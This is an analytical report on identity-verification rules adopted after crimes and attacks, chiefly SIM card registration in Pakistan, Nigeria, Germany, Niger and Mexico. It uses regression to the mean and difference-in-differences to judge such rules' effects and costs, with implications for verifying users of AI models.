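# Identity Requirements Introduced After Incidents, and What They Imply for Verifying Users of AI Models

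## What an identity requirement does and how to judge one

An identity requirement is a rule that a person must state, and usually prove, who they are before getting a good or service. Governments have imposed such rules on SIM cards, bank accounts, some chemicals and some cold medicines, often in response to a bombing, a drug epidemic or a terrorist attack. AI companies have now begun asking some of their users for identification. Anthropic may ask users of its chatbot Claude for a physical photo ID and a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may ask for a copy of a government ID, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* The older rules have been in force long enough to show what such checks can do, as long as we distinguish between the several things that "identity check" can mean.

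### The steps of an identity check

Suppose arsonists in an invented province, North, have been using gasoline from cans, and the government makes gas stations check the identity of anyone who fills a can. The clerk first asks for the customer's name. This step is identification, and it yields only a claim. The clerk then verifies the claim by inspecting the customer's driver's license and comparing its photograph with the customer's face.

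NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, a guideline from the US standards agency, separates verification into two tests. The first establishes that the document is genuine and its details are correct, and the second establishes that the person holding it is the person to whom the government issued it. A stolen license passes the first test but should fail the second, while a forged license with the forger's own photograph fails the first and passes the second.

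The clerk may then record the name, date and quantity in a purchase log, and may screen the customer by comparing the name with a list, such as one of convicted arsonists. A provincial office may link logs from different stations and notice that one man filled cans at nine of them in a week. After a fire, a detective may trace the buyer by reading the log of the station whose label is on a burnt can. A rule can include any of these steps without the later ones, and many logs have never been linked.

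None of the steps shows what the customer intends. NIST's guideline does not cover whether a person is suitable for a service, and a customer who gives a true name and a genuine document could have any purpose.

### Four ways a check might reduce harm

An identity requirement works most directly by letting the seller refuse customers who have no valid document, are on a list, or have already bought the legal maximum. This requires documents that are hard to forge or borrow. NIST grades documents partly by how rigorously the issuer checked the holder, and reserves its top grade for those with a digital signature that a verifier can test. The seller also needs a reason to refuse a particular customer, which is harder to get. US banks check new customers against lists of known or suspected terrorists, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests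 that AI developers could do the same for people who seek access to models with dangerous capabilities. But a list includes only people who have already come to someone's notice, so it can miss first offenders and straw buyers, who have valid identity but buy for someone else.

An identity requirement may deter other offenders from trying to buy, because they expect that giving their name would lead the police to them. This can work even if nobody reads the log, as long as offenders believe they could be traced. It does little to deter an attacker who plans to die or one who has borrowed someone else's ID. Deterrence is also very hard to measure, because there is no record of purchases that were never attempted. The requirement can also keep away lawful customers who dislike giving their name.

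Detection means finding a suspicious pattern across transactions that look innocent one by one. It requires every seller's log in one database, an identifier that stays the same from shop to shop, and a person or program watching. The Chattanoogan's *State Comptroller Releases Report On Methamphetamine Production In Tennessee* says that before the state linked its pharmacies' sales records for a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, officers had to drive from store to store and search handwritten logbooks. Occupational Health & Safety's *Prescription-only Pseudoephedrine Approach Working, GAO Reports* (2013) quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, as saying that linked logs could block purchases over the legal limit and help police find drug labs, but that producers got round them by smurfing, which means splitting a large purchase among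 many people so that each stays under the limit. Offenders who know the limit can work out how small each purchase must be. Shah and colleagues note that bank customers did much the same when US law made banks report transactions over $10,000 in a day.

Tracing begins after the harm. The investigator needs an object or account that leads back to a particular sale, an accurate record that the seller has kept, the legal power to read it, and enough time. The name in the record must also lead to the person who used the item, who may not be the buyer. Tracing prevents later crimes by leading to an offender's detention, and any deterrent effect of the identity requirement depends on it.

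Advocates of identity rules often claim several of these effects together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes verifying the buyers of large amounts of computing power, cites in two consecutive sentences traceable records, deterrence, and high-risk customers being "blocked or flagged". Each claim needs its own evidence. A register may help detectives without ever stopping a sale, and a rule may turn away thousands of customers without turning away any offenders.

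### Five questions for each rule

1. What incident set the rule off, and would the rule have changed it? If the attackers used their own genuine documents, a demand for genuine documents would have left their plot intact. Such a rule may still do good against other crimes, but its supporters then have to argue from those crimes and not from the attack.

2. How many people complied? This covers sellers as well as buyers. A clerk who wants to close a sale can type in any name, so a high count of registered customers is weak evidence until someone has tested a sample of the entries.

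3. Did offenders use straw buyers or substitutes? Economists and criminologists speak of displacement when offenders move to a source, method or place that the rule does not cover. North's arsonists could send a cousin to the gas station, siphon fuel from a parked car or switch to paint thinner.

4. Did the final harm fall, and not only the regulated activity? Sales of canned gasoline could drop by half while the fires continued. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) describes a partial version of this: seizures of methamphetamine labs and dumpsites declined after the US restricted sales of the cold medicine, then rose again as producers changed how they obtained it and how they made the drug. Counts of seizures have a further weakness, because better records lead police to more labs. One Tennessee senator took reports of more labs as proof that the state's linked database was working, as The Chattanoogan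 reported. If a rise and a fall both count as success, the figure cannot test the rule.

5. What did the rule cost lawful users? They pay in time, in fees, in personal data that someone may leak, and sometimes by losing the service altogether. If 100,000 people a year fill cans in North and the check takes two minutes, residents give up about 3,300 hours a year whether or not an arsonist ever comes to the counter. People without documents pay most. NIST provides for trained referees who can make exceptions, and for acquaintances who can vouch for, say, a homeless applicant. Few shops could offer either.

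### Regression to the mean

Whether the rule reduced the final harm is the hardest of these things to establish, because governments often act just after an unusually bad year. Suppose North usually has about 20 arson fires a year, with some random variation. One year it has 30, the newspapers cover them, and the government introduces the gasoline rule. The next year there are 15, and a minister announces that the rule has cut arson in half.

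The year of 30 fires was bad luck, however, and without the rule the best guess for the next year would have been 20 again. The next summer was also wet, which prevented about four fires in every province, so North should have expected 16 fires without the rule. The rule prevented one fire, although the before-and-after difference was 15.

Statisticians call the first of these errors regression to the mean. An unusually high value tends to be followed by one nearer the average, because part of what made it high was chance. The psychologist Campbell (1969) explains in *Reforms as Experiments* that in any fluctuating series of numbers, the value after the highest point so far will on average be lower. A National Academies report on highway safety shows the same pattern in crashes on stretches of road that nobody altered between 1995 and 2000. Stretches with more crashes than average in the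 first three years had fewer in the next three, and stretches that started with none had more.

The classic public policy example also concerns roads. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and two days before Christmas its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every convicted speeder would lose their license for at least 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the program with saving 40 lives. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross looked at deaths from 1951 to 1959. The fall after the crackdown was less than half the size of the rise just before it, and barely larger than the falls in several ordinary years. They thought it plausible that the high 1955 figure had prompted the crackdown, in which case some drop was to be expected anyway. Likewise, when an identity requirement follows a spate of attacks, some of any later drop might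 have happened without it.

For officials who wanted to learn whether a reform worked, Campbell recommended addressing chronic problems or waiting a year or two after a peak before acting, but few governments could follow that advice after a bombing.

### Difference-in-differences

An analyst who cannot choose a rule's timing can still look for a comparison. Difference-in-differences estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change where the rule applied with the change where it did not. Suppose a neighboring province, South, had no gasoline rule.

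| Province | Fires in a usual year | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (rule) | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| South (no rule) | 25 | 25 | 21 |

The estimate is North's change minus South's change: (15 − 30) − (21 − 25) = −11. The subtraction removes the effect of the wet summer, which South also had, but not North's bad luck in the starting year, so the estimate overstates the reduction by ten fires. Starting from a usual year instead gives (15 − 20) − (21 − 25) = −1, which is the right answer. The method therefore needs several years of figures from before the rule, and a starting point other than the peak.

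Campbell and Ross used an early form of the method. They compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts and found that deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and by more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which weakens the case that the crackdown caused Connecticut's drop. But Connecticut's rate kept falling through 1959 while Rhode Island's climbed, and regression to the mean does not plausibly explain a gap that widens for three more years. Campbell and Ross concluded that the reduction was sustained but that they had no unequivocal proof of its cause. Comparing neighbors can also overstate a rule's effect. If North's arsonists start setting fires in South instead, South's fires rise, and subtracting South's change from North's makes the rule look more effective than it is.

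The method assumes that, without the rule, the two places would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers usually check whether the two places followed similar trends before the rule. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that passing this check does not prove the assumption holds, since trends can run in parallel for years and then diverge.

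There is reason to expect parallel trends to fail for rules that follow incidents, because past outcomes influence who adopts them. Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated this kind of influence with 10 million subjects under several assumptions about how outcomes develop. Parallel trends held in only one setup, where the comparison group was everyone who did not yet have the policy and each period's outcome started from where the last one ended, so that a peak became the new level instead of a passing spike.

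The estimate of how many fires the rule prevented in North depends heavily on that distinction. If a new gang set the 30 fires and would have carried on, the province should have expected 26 fires after the wet summer, so the rule prevented 11 and the first estimate was correct. Figures from one bad year aren't enough to tell whether the cause was a gang or bad luck, but knowing who set the fires might be.

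The error can make a policy look either better or worse than it is. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) describes the familiar case, in which a policy looks better. People tend to enter job training just after a dip in earnings, and their pay would have recovered on average anyway, so difference-in-differences counts the recovery as an effect of the training. Zhang also re-estimated the effect of US family planning programs, which were more likely to reach counties with high recent birth rates. There, matching counties on their recent and long-run histories gave larger estimated falls in fertility than difference-in-differences did.

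Shahn's rule of thumb is that the method suits a policy's unintended effects better than its intended effect, because the unintended effects seldom prompted the policy. For identity requirements, this favors the fifth question over the fourth. Governments don't introduce SIM registration to reduce the number of lawful customers with phones, so comparing places can give cleaner evidence on how many of those customers lost their lines than on how many attacks the rule prevented.

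## SIM card registration after terrorist attacks

A SIM card identifies a phone line to a mobile network. Customers on monthly contracts give their names so that the operator can bill them. Prepaid customers pay in advance, and in many countries they could buy a SIM card for cash without saying who they were. Prepaid lines made up 72% of mobile subscriptions at the end of 2020, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a position paper from the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. Compulsory registration requires operators to record these customers' identities and give them to the authorities on request.

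### Which laws followed which attacks

South Africa passed a SIM registration law in 2002, followed by Switzerland and Brazil in 2003 and Germany in 2004. By early 2021, 157 governments required some proof of identity from anyone buying a SIM card, according to the *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes such laws. In Europe, Cullen International found that 19 of the 28 countries it studied require prepaid customers to register (*19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers*, 2025).

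Governments usually present these laws as measures against terrorism and crime, but the link to a particular attack is often loose.

| Country | Rule | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Registration, 2003 | Ratification of UN conventions against terrorism |
| Germany | Registration, 2004 | General revision of telecommunications law |
| Pakistan | Fingerprint check extended to every SIM, 2015 | Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, December 2014 |
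| Poland | Registration, 2016 | Coming NATO summit and World Youth Day |
| Belgium | Registration, 2016 | Terrorist attacks in Belgium |
| Romania | Registration, 2019 (struck down in 2020) | Better operation of the emergency number |

Belgium best fits the pattern of registration following an attack, since parliament passed its law in a package after attacks at home. Switzerland had suffered no such attack at home. According to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), its parliament debated registration alongside treaties on terrorist financing and bombings, and the politician Doris Leuthard argued that 60 to 70% of intercept operations involved prepaid phones. Germany's law implemented five EU directives, and the European Court of Human Rights mentioned no attack when it described the law's origin in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). Spain also requires registration,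 but Privacy International's timeline gives neither a date nor a cause for the rule, so it does not support a link to the Madrid train bombings of March 2004.

Attacks do not always lead to registration laws. Britain considered registration after the London bombings of July 2005 and decided against it. In the law review article *Missed Connections*, Krishnakumar points out that the United States, Britain and Israel have no compulsory registration, although terrorists often target them and their security services are among the most capable. He also notes reports that terrorists used unregistered prepaid phones to try to set off explosives in New York and to coordinate attacks in Paris. Those reports show that anonymous phones were convenient for the attackers, but not that they would have been unable to get phones in someone else's name.

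### Recording a name and checking it against a register

Recording customers' names without checking them can achieve little, as Germany's original law shows. From 2004 operators had to store each customer's name, address and date of birth, but until 2016 the law did not make them check these details against a document. German parliamentary papers cited by the European Court of Human Rights described false entries as a mass phenomenon, and many police requests had produced nothing useful. Parliament then required customers to show an identity card, a passport or another official document. In Hungary, about 200,000 SIM cards were registered in a single person's name, according to BusinessLIVE's *Security and Telecommunications* (2017), and a count of registered lines would have included them all.

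A document check is better, but the person making it is often a shopkeeper who earns a commission on the sale. GSMA's 2013 paper mentions reports from Australia that criminals bought phone shops, which gave them a steady supply of untraceable SIM cards. An honest seller can compare a face with a photograph, but usually can't tell whether a convincing identity card from another region is genuine, which is the first of the two tests in NIST's guideline.

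In a live check, the state verifies the customer's identity instead of the shop. The shop's device sends the customer's identity number and details, and in some countries a fingerprint, to the national register. The register compares them with what the state stored when it issued the identity card, then returns an approval or a refusal. The operator activates the line only on approval. Checking the number and details catches invented identities but may miss a customer using someone else's card, which the fingerprint is meant to catch. Live checks also have a privacy advantage, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), because the operator can keep only the approval and need not store copies of documents.

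None of this can work without a national identity system that already has a record of nearly everyone. Under Nigeria's 2011 rule, operators took each customer's fingerprints and photograph but did not compare them with a national database. The fingerprints linked a person to a SIM card, which could help police who already held a suspect, but they could not show that the customer had given a true name. GSMA warned in 2016 that professional criminals could use fraudulent documents to create false registrations. Where the national register has gaps, a live check also refuses honest people. The World Bank estimated at the time that 1.5 billion people had no official identity.

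Even a perfect live check identifies only the person at the counter. Heads of household often buy SIM cards for the whole family, and in some places more than a quarter of people said that other adults in their home used a SIM in someone else's name, according to GSMA's *Uncredentialed and Underserved* (2021). In Chad, unlike in most countries, a person without papers can register in their own name if someone with papers vouches for them, and the operator records both. This gives police the name of the likely end user, though only the guarantor has confirmed it.

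### Pakistan's fingerprint check

Pakistan introduced registration on paper in 2008, and GSMA's 2016 account describes that system as unreliable and ineffective. In October 2013 the government proposed linking registration to the fingerprints held by the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues the country's identity cards. From mid-2014 anyone buying a new SIM had to pass this fingerprint check.

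In December 2014, Taliban gunmen attacked an army-run school in Peshawar and killed more than 130 students. The government responded with a 20-point National Action Plan, which extended the fingerprint check to every SIM already in use (The Express Tribune, *SIM verification policy will do little to curb terrorism*, 2015). Customers had until 13 April 2015 to visit a shop or lose their line. The fingerprint system already existed, but the attack persuaded the government to apply it to everyone quickly.

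At the shop, the customer gave an identity number and a fingerprint, and the operator's device sent both to NADRA for immediate verification. The Supreme Court had ruled that nobody could hold more than five SIMs, a limit the state could enforce only if it could count each person's SIMs. By the deadline, the five operators had verified 108 million of about 135 million SIMs, and they disconnected the other 27 million.

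The 108 million figure is a count of SIMs, although news reports said that over 100 million people had been fingerprinted. At five SIMs per person, as few as 22 million people could have held them, though the true number was surely much higher. GSMA thought it likely that many of the 27 million disconnected lines belonged to people who had re-registered another SIM, and that some belonged to poor or vulnerable customers who could not register before the tight deadline. Nobody seems to have counted either group.

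GSMA credited the speed of the exercise to preparation. NADRA's database already existed, operators had already connected to it, and NADRA waived its usual fee for each check. The government also warned on television and radio that it would cut off anyone who did not register. The operators still paid inflated prices for fingerprint readers and suspended their other investments. Fingerprint readers can also reject genuine customers. If they had done so 1% of the time, 108 million checks would have produced about a million wrongful refusals at the first attempt.

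The exercise therefore did very well on compliance, the second of the five questions for judging a rule. GSMA offers no evidence on the fourth, whether the final harm fell. It reports that operators had cleaner customer records, could offer new services, and could open mobile money accounts without a further identity check. These are real gains, especially for people without bank accounts, but the government had justified the exercise as a response to the murder of schoolchildren.

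### Nigeria's identity numbers and its kidnappings

Nigeria tried to fix its unverified SIM register by making subscribers link each SIM to a National Identification Number, which the state gives to citizens and legal residents. The aim was to help the police find kidnappers, who normally demand ransom by phone. The program began in 2020, and operators blocked the lines of people who did not comply. According to HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria's Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage*, the regulator counted 125 million linked lines by April 2022 and more than 153 million by August 2024, when it put the compliance rate at 96%.

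Kidnappers in Nigeria kept phoning victims' families even after most SIM cards were linked to identity numbers. In January 2024, when about 70% of lines were linked, gunmen abducted a father and his six daughters from their home near Abuja. They phoned the family repeatedly to negotiate, and killed one of the daughters when the ransom was late. In *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria's NIN-SIM Policy*, Badmus recounts that in November 2025, with linking almost complete, attackers took more than 300 students and staff in one raid in Niger State and 25 schoolgirls in Kebbi State. He counts at least ten major school kidnappings in 2024 and 2025, affecting over 670 students.

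These figures suggest that registration did little to deter the kidnappers or stop them from getting phones. They do not prove that the policy failed, because kidnapping might have risen faster without it.

Nigerians disagree about why. Ali Pantami, the minister who had enforced the policy, blamed the security agencies for not using the data, and said he knew of three operations in which they had used it successfully. Badmus also blames slow coordination between agencies, but adds that criminals may be using SIMs registered fraudulently through corrupt agents or stolen identities. Faster access to the data would help if the police could trace the callers but don't, but it would point them to the wrong people if the lines are in other people's names. Publishing what the police found when they traced a sample of ransom calls would do much to settle the question.

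### Evidence on crime

GSMA's 2013 paper found no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime, and none that its absence raises the risk of crime or terrorism. GSMA repeated the first finding in 2016 and in its current position paper. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its members pay for the fingerprint readers and record-keeping, and lose revenue from every line they cut off. A lack of studies also does not show that registration has no effect.

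Authors with no financial interest in SIM card sales have reached the same view. Krishnakumar found that governments offered mostly anecdotes as evidence. Writing about Tanzania, ENACT (2020), a research program on organized crime in Africa, said that no empirical evidence shows that compulsory registration reduces crime. Its wording is so close to GSMA's that it may well come from there.

According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the European Commission complained in 2011 that member states had provided no evidence that their national SIM registration rules worked. In 2012 it invited all member states to submit evidence of actual or potential benefits. After reading the answers, the home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said there was no evidence of any need for a common EU approach, whether for criminal investigation or for the single market. Her statement was about a common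 EU rule, and national rules could still help national investigations. But governments that already had such rules had a chance to make the case for them, and their answers did not persuade the Commission to act.

Later work has not filled the gap. *Harnessing Biometric SIM Registration in Fighting Insecurity and Criminality in South-Eastern Nigeria* (Njoku, 2026) concludes that fingerprint registration can significantly strengthen security if institutions support it. But the paper is a review of documents that does not count crimes before or after the rule, and it reports that criminals use stolen, cloned and pre-registered SIMs. In the Philippines, where the president signed a registration law in October 2022, police recorded 42.9% less cybercrime after full implementation, according to the Manila Bulletin. This is the same kind of before-and-after figure that misled the minister in North,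 and it cannot separate the law's effect from a passing wave of scams or a change in how victims report them.

In principle, researchers could measure the effects of these laws better with difference-in-differences, because governments adopted them in different years and dozens never did. But many countries with registration laws keep poor records of kidnapping and extortion, and some governments adopted the laws because crime had just risen.

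### What investigators gain

The best argument for registration is that it helps police trace phone numbers, whatever its effect on crime rates. A detective who finds an unknown number on a victim's phone can ask the operator for a name and get one in minutes. German authorities queried subscriber data through the automated system 26.6 million times in 2008 and 34.8 million times in 2015, counting both contract and prepaid customers. Officials evidently find the register useful, although these figures don't measure how many queries led to an arrest.

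A 2011 kidnapping in Niger, often used as an example, shows the value of phone records rather than of a register of names. Gunmen seized two Frenchmen in the capital, Niamey. According to a police source who spoke to AFP for *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013), investigators followed phones and SIM cards from Niger through Nigeria to Mali and found the number of an intermediary between two jihadist groups, Boko Haram and Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb. Niger did not order registration until 2012, so the investigators relied on records of which phones and SIMs had been where.

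The same distinction matters for the evidence that the European Commission compiled from member states and Europol, the EU's police agency, on how retained communications data help investigators. Those data covered the time, place and parties of calls as well as the subscriber's identity. Finding the name is often the last step in tracing someone through such data, but the other records can exist without it.

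In January 2020 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's SIM registration rule in *Breyer v. Germany* by six votes to one. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two civil liberties campaigners, had argued that Germany violated their right to private life by making operators store their details. They also said that anyone could evade the rule with a false name or a foreign SIM, and that it had not reduced crime.

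The Court found that storing the data interfered with private life only to a limited degree, because operators kept only details such as the number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, and no record of calls or movements. It also found that registration greatly simplified and sped up investigations, and that the law was still useful even if some people could get round it. Finally, it considered the safeguards adequate. Operators had to delete the data at the end of the year after a contract ended, each authority needed its own legal power to request them, and independent data protection officials could inspect the requests. Because only 15 of 34 European states surveyed required such storage, the Court saw no consensus and left Germany more room to choose.

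Judge Ranzoni, who dissented, thought the majority had underestimated the intrusion on privacy. A name and number reveal little by themselves, he argued, but they make it possible to link every call and message to a person. He also objected that officials could search with incomplete names, so one query could return many people whose only link to the case was a similar name. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether to judge the register by its contents, which resemble a phone book, or by what it lets officials learn, which brings it closer to the mass retention of call records that the EU's highest court had struck down.

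The ruling is narrow in scope because the Court examined the German law as it stood in January 2008, before customers had to show an identity document, and did not consider fingerprints. It also decided only that a government may reasonably expect registration to help, without deciding whether it does.

Nineteen days later, Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's SIM registration rule, the second time it had rejected one. The judges did so against the wishes of the government, which had introduced registration by emergency ordinance.

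Britain's refusal is better evidence about whether registration is useful, because it came from the people who would have used the data. An expert group of police, intelligence agencies and phone companies studied the question after the 2005 bombings. A minister, Lord West, told parliament in 2007 that the group expected no significant new benefit to investigations and thought compulsory registration would weaken the existing voluntary schemes. The group's report is confidential, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning, and the phone companies had their own interest in the answer. Not all officials agreed. In 2020 an official review of how police deal with drug gangs said that anonymous SIM cards enabled crime and called for the Home Office to look at the issue again, as Statewatch's *UK* reported.

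### What registration cost lawful users

The best study of any SIM registration law is about its side effects, as expected from Shahn's rule of thumb. Niger's government gave subscribers until late November 2013 to show identity papers, then cut off the 1.7 million lines (out of 5.4 million) that were still unregistered. Annan and Sanoh (2017), in *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, used the cut-off to study how mobile phones affect rural households.

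Households with phones are probably richer and better placed to run a business, so comparing them with households without phones would be misleading. Annan and Sanoh therefore used the mandate as an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes phone use for reasons unrelated to a household's business prospects. If the mandate affected businesses only through phones, any fall in business it caused must be due to the loss of phone use.

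They estimated that a household that stopped using mobile phones became about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming. Most of the loss was in service businesses, small income-earning activities and crop processing, and there were signs that women lost more than men. The figure applies to households that lost mobile use, not to all 1.7 million disconnected lines, some of which must have been spares. It also depends on the assumption about the mandate. People who failed to register may have lived farther from towns or lacked papers, and either could hold back a business anyway. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would be a large loss for poor families under a policy with no measured effect on crime.

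Elsewhere the evidence consists of counts of lost subscriptions. Telenor Myanmar lost 6.3 million in the third quarter of 2020 after it deactivated SIMs to comply with government directives, according to Privacy International's timeline. Some of these were probably spare lines too, but the disconnections came during the pandemic, when it was harder to do without a phone.

Registration also makes it easy for a government to deny SIM cards to a whole group. Bangladesh has checked SIM buyers' fingerprints against its national identity database since 2015. In September 2017, citing security, it banned operators from selling SIM cards to Rohingya refugees, who had fled there from Myanmar, whether or not they had done anything suspicious.

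People who do register face a different risk, which is that their data may leak. Indonesia made registration compulsory in 2017. In August 2022 a hacker using the name Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion SIM registration records, including national identity numbers, phone numbers and operator names. Customers can change a leaked phone number fairly easily, but they usually keep the same identity number for life.

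In Tanzania, prosecutors have used SIM registration offenses against critics. The comedian Idris Sultan posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of President John Magufuli in an oversized suit. In May 2020 prosecutors charged him with failing to register a SIM card that had previously belonged to someone else, and he had to post a bond of about $6,550. Zara Kay, an Australian activist, spent 32 hours in police custody in December 2020. The accusations against her included posting criticism of the president on social media and using a SIM registered to a relative, which is common in many families.

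## Mexico's three attempts to register mobile phones

Since 2009 Mexico has tried three times to link mobile phones to named people, each time to stop criminals who extort money or demand ransoms by phone. Registration should be more likely to work against these crimes than against bombings, because the criminal makes the demand over a phone line, and the line's owner is an obvious person for the police to look for.

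### RENAUT, 2009 to 2012

In December 2008 Mexico's Senate voted to require phone companies to collect each buyer's name, address and fingerprints and give them to investigators on request. Street vendors sold phones and chips for cash, and it was unclear how they would be made to comply. In *Registry of Cell Phone Owners*, the security writer Schneier (2008) asked how easily phones could be stolen and doubted the value of measures that only make criminals change tactics.

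The decree creating the register, known as RENAUT, appeared on 9 February 2009. It made the Interior Ministry's population registry responsible for the data, according to Portal Político. Customers had until 10 April 2010 to register. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mexico Still Plans to Cut Service to Millions of Cell Phones*, they had registered 58.3 million of 83.5 million phones by then, which left about 25 million facing disconnection.

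Telcel, which had more than 70% of the market, won an injunction that let it keep serving unregistered customers. It argued that the deadline was too short for a company of its size, and said it had been registering about 100,000 customers a day (both figures are from The News' *Telcel Granted Renaut Extension*, 2010). At that pace, Telcel would have needed almost six more months if 70% of the unregistered phones were its own. Some of the unregistered customers did not want to register. *Ni con goma* ("Not even with glue"; Guzik, 2016), a book chapter, describes resistance to RENAUT and two other Mexican identification programs. People refused to join programs they found invasive or insecure, and companies objected to the cost.

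The 58 million entries were also of doubtful quality. Customers registered with their CURP, the population number that Mexico gives each resident, but the system could not validate what they entered. A citizens' council on public security in Mexico City complained that people were using fake CURPs, or those of public officials, undetected. One of its directors thought a reliable register could be two years away. The Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano's *El gran hermano, riesgos de seguridad en la iniciativa de la Ley* (2025) puts the number of registered lines at only about 20 million, which is hard to reconcile with the telecommunications regulator's count.

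Nearly a year after the deadline, the regulator's head, Mony de Swaan, called the registration a success but said the authorities had failed to link the records to fingerprints. He asked the security agencies to find out whether RENAUT was working, because the regulator had no power to judge that. He also wanted the phone companies to build and run the database themselves, with the Interior Ministry validating each CURP. Portal Político reported that a Senate committee accepted the case for a register but asked the interior minister how he could vouch for the accuracy of the data.

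The data also leaked, and in 2010 sellers offered the RENAUT database for 500 pesos, or about $40. A list of names and phone numbers helps people who extort strangers by phone, so the leak may have increased the risk that the register was supposed to reduce. Mexico repealed the law about three years after enacting it, according to Privacy International, and in March 2012 the federal data protection institute ordered the data deleted.

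### The claim that extortion rose by 40%

Opponents of registration often say that extortion rose by 40% and kidnapping by 8% while RENAUT was in operation. The digital rights group R3D used both figures against Mexico's second register in its *Ficha técnica sobre la minuta sobre el Padrón Nacional de Usuarios* (2021), which has footnotes for several other claims but gives no source for these two. The 40% could refer to crimes reported to the police, calls to a hotline or estimates from a survey of victims, and these can change independently of each other. The period covered is also unclear, since customers began registering in 2009 but the deadline was April 2010.

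Even an accurate figure would not show that RENAUT increased extortion or failed to reduce it. If extortion would have risen by 60% without the register, a rise of 40% would mean the register had prevented one crime in eight. National totals cannot show what would have happened without the register, because RENAUT applied everywhere in Mexico and no state could serve as a comparison, as South did in the arson example. Victims might also have become more willing to report threats once the government was asking everyone to register their phones to combat extortion.

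The figure still has some value as evidence. Since regression to the mean usually makes such rules look more effective than they are, a large rise would make it less likely that RENAUT had a strong effect. But it would not rule one out, because extortion may have been growing for other reasons during President Felipe Calderón's campaign against organized crime. Guzik wrote in *Making Things Stick* (2016) that extortion had fallen in recent years, by which time RENAUT had been repealed. Blaming the register for the rise would, by the same reasoning, mean crediting its repeal with the fall.

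### PANAUT and the Supreme Court

The second register, PANAUT, was supposed to make false names much harder to use. Its supporters pointed out that 83% of Mexico's more than 120 million lines used prepaid SIM cards, which anyone could buy at a corner store. One said that criminals had used up to 17 prepaid phones in a single kidnapping, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Kidnap capital Mexico eyes biometric phone registry*. The Senate approved the bill by 54 votes to 49 on 13 April 2021, Pórtico reported.

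Anyone buying a SIM card would have had to show identification and proof of address, and to provide fingerprints, iris images or facial features. People who failed to provide them would have lost the line and faced a fine of almost 90,000 pesos, about $4,500, according to Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves cell phone users registry that will collect biometric data*. Phone companies would have collected the data for a central database run by the telecommunications regulator. The database would also have held each customer's name, nationality, CURP and document number, and the time the SIM card became active, according to Biometric Update's *Mexico’s national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances*.

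As in Nigeria, stored fingerprints would have exposed false names only if someone had compared them with a state record. R3D listed other ways to get around the register, including cloned SIM cards, internet calls, stolen phones and SIM cards from the United States, where buyers do not have to register.

Opponents also objected that the bill presumed a line's registered holder had carried out any legal act made from it, unless there was proof to the contrary. R3D expected this to lead investigators to pursue innocent people. Senator Claudia Ruiz Massieu said it would leave users defenseless. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replied that people already gave fingerprints to their banks, and that phone companies opposed the register because they feared losing sales.

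R3D also argued that the police did not need the register, because they could already locate a phone in real time and obtain stored location data from the companies, even for prepaid lines. Investigators had traced many phone crimes to Mexican prisons, and the argument is strongest for these crimes. Location data can place a phone inside a prison no matter who bought the SIM card, while the registered buyer may be a relative or a stranger on the outside. These police powers can also be abused, and R3D found that in 2016 and 2017 the authorities used them without a judge's prior approval 85% of the time.

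The Supreme Court struck PANAUT down in 2022. According to the Observatorio, the Court held that the state may obtain biometric data only in exceptional cases, and that the register was a tool for intruding on privacy. Those reasons seem to leave room for a register that holds less data, such as the German one that the European Court of Human Rights upheld. The government had expected building PANAUT to take up to three years, and the ruling came well before then, so this attempt provides no evidence about the register's effect on extortion.

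### The current rule

Under a new telecommunications law, phone companies may serve only lines whose holders have shown official identification. The Observatorio warned in May 2025, when the law was still a bill, that it would revive RENAUT or PANAUT. The new regulator, the CRT, published its guidelines on 9 December 2025. From 9 January 2026, buyers of a new line had to register before using it, and owners of existing lines had until 30 June, according to Mexico News Daily's *Starting Friday, cell users in Mexico must link their phones*.

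The customer gives a CURP and shows a voter card or passport, and the company automatically validates the document's details. Customers who register online also go through a biometric check, and after three failed attempts they must register in person, according to El Cronista. The company then links the name and CURP to the phone number and deletes the other data and images. Investigators can request the information under the code of criminal procedure, according to Selecciones. This arrangement is close to what De Swaan had recommended for RENAUT.

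| | RENAUT | PANAUT | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the data | Interior Ministry | Telecommunications regulator | Each phone company |
| Biometrics | Planned, but never linked to the records | Stored centrally | Used for online checks, then deleted |
| Validation | None that worked | Never in operation | Automatic check of the official document |
| Outcome | Repeal about three years after enactment | Struck down in 2022 | Last deadline on 31 December 2026 |

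The current design solves RENAUT's main problem, because a made-up CURP should now fail the check. It also spreads the data among companies, so a thief would have to break into several systems to get what one leak exposed in 2010. But Mexico's population law also provides for a CURP with a photograph and fingerprints, managed by the government's digital agency. An official who obtains the CURP behind a phone number might therefore be able to get that person's biometric data, even though the phone company has deleted its own copy.

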